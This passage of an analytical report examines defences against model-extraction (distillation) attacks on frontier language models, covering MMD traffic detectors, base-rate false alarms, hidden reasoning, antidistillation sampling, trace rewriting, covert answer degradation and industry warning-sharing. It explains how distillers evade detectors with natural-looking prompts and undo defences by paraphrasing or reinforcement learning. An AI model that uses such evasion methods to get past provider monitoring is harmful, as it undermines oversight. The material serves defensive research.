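Traffic detectors look at many questions together. The method of Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a batch of incoming questions with ordinary traffic, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

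MMD² = A + B − 2C

A is the average similarity between pairs of incoming questions, B is the average between pairs of ordinary questions, and C is the average between an incoming question and an ordinary one. If the incoming questions resemble ordinary ones, the three averages are about equal and the result, A + B − 2C, is close to zero. If A is 0.6, B is 0.4 and C is 0.3, the result is 0.4, which suggests that someone is asking a narrow or otherwise unusual set of questions. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of ordinary traffic with one another, so it needs no examples of extraction.

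Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 pairings of extraction questions with ordinary ones, in batches of 1,500. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches and caught every batch that came entirely from a distiller. It caught 93.7% of batches in which 10% of the questions came from a distiller, and 59.0% of those in which 5% did. An older detector, PRADA, wrongly flagged 7.3% of ordinary batches and caught only 77.8% of those that came entirely from a distiller.

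The ordinary traffic in most of these pairings came from one narrow task, such as judging film reviews. A frontier model's customers ask about nearly everything, so a distiller's questions would be harder to tell apart from theirs.

Two of the same researchers worked on the October benchmark, which tested three detectors on batches of 50 questions.

| Detector | SeqKD batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | Ordinary batches wrongly flagged |
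|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0 of 4 |

QEDKS expands a few starting questions into hundreds of similar ones, and two of the detectors detected this pattern every time. SeqKD took its questions from a collection in which 80% were prompts from real chatbot users, and MMD detected none of its batches. SeqKD's smaller batches may have made it harder to detect, but MMD detected every QEDKS batch of the same size, so the natural-looking questions are probably the main reason. LoRD, SODA and GAD used the same collection and would presumably be just as hard to detect.

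The false-alarm figures are almost meaningless. With no false alarms in four batches, the true rate could still be above 50%.

Natural questions are also a problem in practice. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their own customers' requests to Claude. A detector that examines only the questions would have trouble flagging such requests, because real people wrote them for ordinary purposes.

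### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Traffic detectors have the same trouble with rare cases as tests of finished models. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the accounts that are extracting and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, and that one account in 10,000 is extracting. A provider with a million accounts would then have 100 guilty ones:

100 × 0.95 = 95 guilty accounts flagged

999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 innocent accounts flagged

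The detector flags about ten innocent accounts for each guilty one. Catching all 100 guilty accounts instead of 95 would barely change the ratio. To flag equal numbers of innocent and guilty accounts, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%. If the June detector's false-alarm rate of 0.3% applied to accounts, the provider would flag about 3,000 innocent accounts along with the 100 guilty ones.

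Repeated testing adds to the problem. If the provider tests every account weekly and the results are independent, the chance that an innocent account triggers at least one alarm in a year is

1 − 0.999⁵² ≈ 5%

A second check can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently of it, about 90 guilty accounts and one innocent account will fail both. Payment records and network addresses are good candidates because they don't depend on what the customer asks. But the mistakes may not be independent, since an innocent small firm that runs several automated accounts on one payment card could fail both checks for the same reason.

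The share of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and providers don't publish the real figure. How much false alarms matter also depends on what the provider does with a flagged account. Sending it to a human reviewer does the customer little harm, whereas suspending it automatically could halt a business.

### Hiding or summarising the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do, seems to protect some skills better than others. In Jiang's experiments, described earlier, it made the student model worse at mathematics but not at programming.

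Jiang also measured how the change would affect customers. The share of mathematics problems on which they received a correct answer fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working after a model has finished should leave its final answer intact, so the deletion probably removed or garbled many answers as well. Customers of commercial reasoning models don't suffer such a loss, because those models write their final answer separately.

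The same problem may make the defence look more effective than it is. If the student trained on damaged answers, its poor result doesn't show what it would have learned from correct answers that omit the working. The student was worse at mathematics after training than before, which suggests that the data harmed it.

Limiting the length of replies harmed customers less but did little to hinder imitation. A limit of 1,024 tokens reduced the accuracy of customers' mathematics answers by about 4% in relative terms and lowered the student model's score from 67.8% to 67.4%. A limit of 512 tokens reduced customers' accuracy by 13% and the student's score to 64.4%.

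People have tried to extract the reasoning that providers hide. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that the output providers still show can help a student model about as much as full traces, once the student has gone through reinforcement learning. Providers could show less, but this would also hurt honest customers. For example, a mathematician and a distiller who ask for the same proof both need every step. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to investigate a model's mistakes.

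### Altering answers so that they teach less

A provider can also leave the reasoning visible and change it so that a student learns less from it. In the best-known method, by Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, the provider uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. At the usual sampling setting, the teacher chooses each token according to

new probability ∝ p × e^(λΔ)

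where p is the token's original probability. Δ estimates how much worse the stand-in would become at some task, such as mathematics, if it learned to write that token. The provider uses λ to control the strength of the effect.

Calculating Δ separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues instead keep two copies of the stand-in, one of them nudged slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. Then

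Δ ≈ (log probability from the worse copy − log probability from the original) / ε

where ε is the size of the nudge. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the original does, learning that token should push a student in the same bad direction.

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their values of Δ are −1, +1 and 0, and λ is 0.5. The new probabilities are 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10. The second token, which had been half as likely as the first, is now the most likely.

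The teacher in the experiments was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its own, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The method used another Qwen model as a stand-in for the student, so it did not depend on guessing the student's design. In one test, the teacher still answered 70% of problems correctly, but training on its reasoning made the student perform worse than before. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only after the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

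The reasoning can be hard to read even when the final answer is correct. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that the method often inserts irrelevant words at the start of the reasoning and between paragraphs. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* argues that tests of such defences should measure fluency as well as accuracy. Strange wording also alerts the distiller, who can discard the affected replies. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to avoid this by changing only a few influential parts of the reasoning.

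Rewriting the whole reasoning trace can keep it fluent. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, rewrite the teacher's reasoning to make it less useful for training. They improved the rewriting instructions by testing different versions on stand-in students and keeping the versions that did the most damage. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20% on two sets of mathematics problems, and their accuracy fell by up to 61.3% compared with students trained on the original traces. The damage was greater for more capable students, perhaps because they learned the corrupted reasoning more thoroughly.

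The teacher's answers even improved, by about 3% on one set and 22% on the other, because the rewriting model, with 120 billion parameters, was correcting the mistakes of a teacher with only 7 billion. A frontier developer does not have a much stronger model to correct its best one, and it would have to pay for a second model to process every protected reply.

The October benchmark found far smaller effects. It tested both methods along with DOGe, which retrains the teacher's last layer to produce text that is harder to learn from. The table gives the students' average scores.

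| Extraction method | Unaltered answers | Antidistillation Sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |

Antidistillation Sampling produced the largest reduction, 3.5 percentage points, against QEDKS. Trace rewriting reduced every score, but by less than one point. Two of the nine altered data sets produced slightly better students. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

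The two sets of results may be compatible. Ma and colleagues trained students on long mathematical reasoning and tested them on mathematics. Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained mainly on replies to everyday questions, and five of their six tests were multiple-choice, where a student can pick the right option without writing any reasoning. Altered reasoning would probably do more damage in Ma and colleagues' experiments. This defence may therefore protect a single skill, but it is unlikely to protect a general assistant.

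Further training can also undo the damage to the student. Javaheri and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen student on answers altered by Antidistillation Sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The students did worse at first. But after reinforcement learning, those from the two weaker settings performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, but customers would not use a teacher weakened that much.

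The student had only half a billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. Still, a defence tested only before reinforcement learning may seem more effective than it is.

A distiller can also rewrite altered answers before training on them. When Ma and colleagues paraphrased their altered traces, student models did even worse. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tested a defence that corrupts the style of the reasoning, and likewise found that a paraphrasing program did not restore the reasoning's value for training. The paper treats a general-purpose language model as the stronger rewriter, and a well-funded company would have one.

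The benchmark's remaining four defences are meant only to identify a student after it has been trained, and they did poorly. Three plant a signal in the teacher's answers, but they rarely produced a clear difference between students trained on marked and unmarked answers. The fourth, DuFFin, compares models' answers to test questions, but usually rated unrelated models as closer to the teacher than the real students were.

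Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried to erase the planted signals by paraphrasing the answers and by translating them into French and back, but the signals were so weak that there was little to erase. Rewriting also hurt the distiller's student model, lowering its average score by 0.1 to 3.6 percentage points with paraphrasing and by 5 to 11 with translation.

### Giving suspects worse answers in secret

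The advisory's most contentious recommendation is that providers "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. Help Net Security lists ways to do this, including varying the answers, limiting the depth of reasoning, reaching correct conclusions by different routes and making the style inconsistent. Providers could also move suspects to a weaker model without telling them.

Providers have a reasonable case for keeping detection secret. The agencies say that when a provider blocks one route to its models, the accused companies' systems automatically switch to another. A distiller that doesn't know it has been detected might instead keep paying for poor training data. But the agencies also say these companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, so the deception may not last long.

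The objection is that innocent customers would unknowingly get worse answers from a weaker model, and might rely on a wrong answer or conclude that the product is bad. If their accounts were suspended instead, they could complain, prove who they are or go elsewhere. In the base-rate example, about ten innocent customers would get the weaker model for each distiller.

How many people degraded answers would affect depends on how certain the provider must be before acting. The advisory's summary refers only to "suspected" attempts, but *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies meant high-confidence cases. If providers acted only when independent evidence agreed, such as suspicious questions together with payment details linked to a known distiller, few innocent customers would be affected. If they relied on a traffic detector alone, most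 of those affected could be innocent.

Protection also depends on how the replies are changed. Jiang replaced 30% of a teacher's replies with plausible wrong answers. The accuracy of the mathematics answers customers received fell from 78.4% to about 60%, while the student's accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points and its programming score rose slightly. The student's rating for general conversation dropped from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. In the same experiments, paraphrasing, which is closer to the agencies' suggestions about style, gave no meaningful protection and introduced errors into customers' code. The November results on corrupted style are more favourable, so a gentle change may sometimes work, at least for reasoning traces.

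The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a model's outputs, but acknowledge that it can make a model less accurate. Jiang considers it impractical for generated text because of the amount of noise it would require.

Secret changes could also distort research. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a provider changes a model's answers. That works for testers the provider knows, but a provider could mistake an independent researcher with an ordinary account for a distiller. The researcher could then publish results for a model that other customers never use.

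When the evidence against an account is only moderately strong, providers would do better to suspend it and allow an appeal than to secretly change the answers it receives. Secret changes are easier to justify when several independent signs point to a known imitation campaign and the answers remain correct.

### Sharing warnings between companies

A distiller who spreads questions across several providers can look unremarkable to each of them. In April 2026 the Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together to counter copying by Chinese competitors. They share information through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

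The agencies' advisory recommends extending such cooperation to cloud platforms and services that resell access. Help Net Security reports that useful details include network addresses, domains, the third-party services involved, and the number and timing of questions. If two providers see accounts from the same network addresses start and stop together, they have better evidence of a single operator than either would have alone.

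OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they share findings, but neither has published how many campaigns this helped to stop. The main argument for sharing is that one company's defences can send a distiller to another company. If a distiller divides a fixed number of questions equally among five providers and one blocks them, the other four each receive 25% more. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable and collected solutions from another American developer's model, which suggests that this happens.

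Sharing can't prevent all distillation, because a distiller can also use an open-weights model. A distiller's switch to an open model may still help the closed developers if that model is a worse teacher, but in the agent experiments it was not always worse.

Ordinary users face a greater risk from shared warnings than from one provider's mistake. A university or an office may send thousands of people's requests through the same network address, and a warning about that address could affect all of them at several companies at once. Exchanging customers' details also raises privacy concerns, and rivals that jointly decide whom to refuse could breach competition law. Companies can limit these risks by sharing the evidence behind a warning, which each company then reviews for itself before acting.
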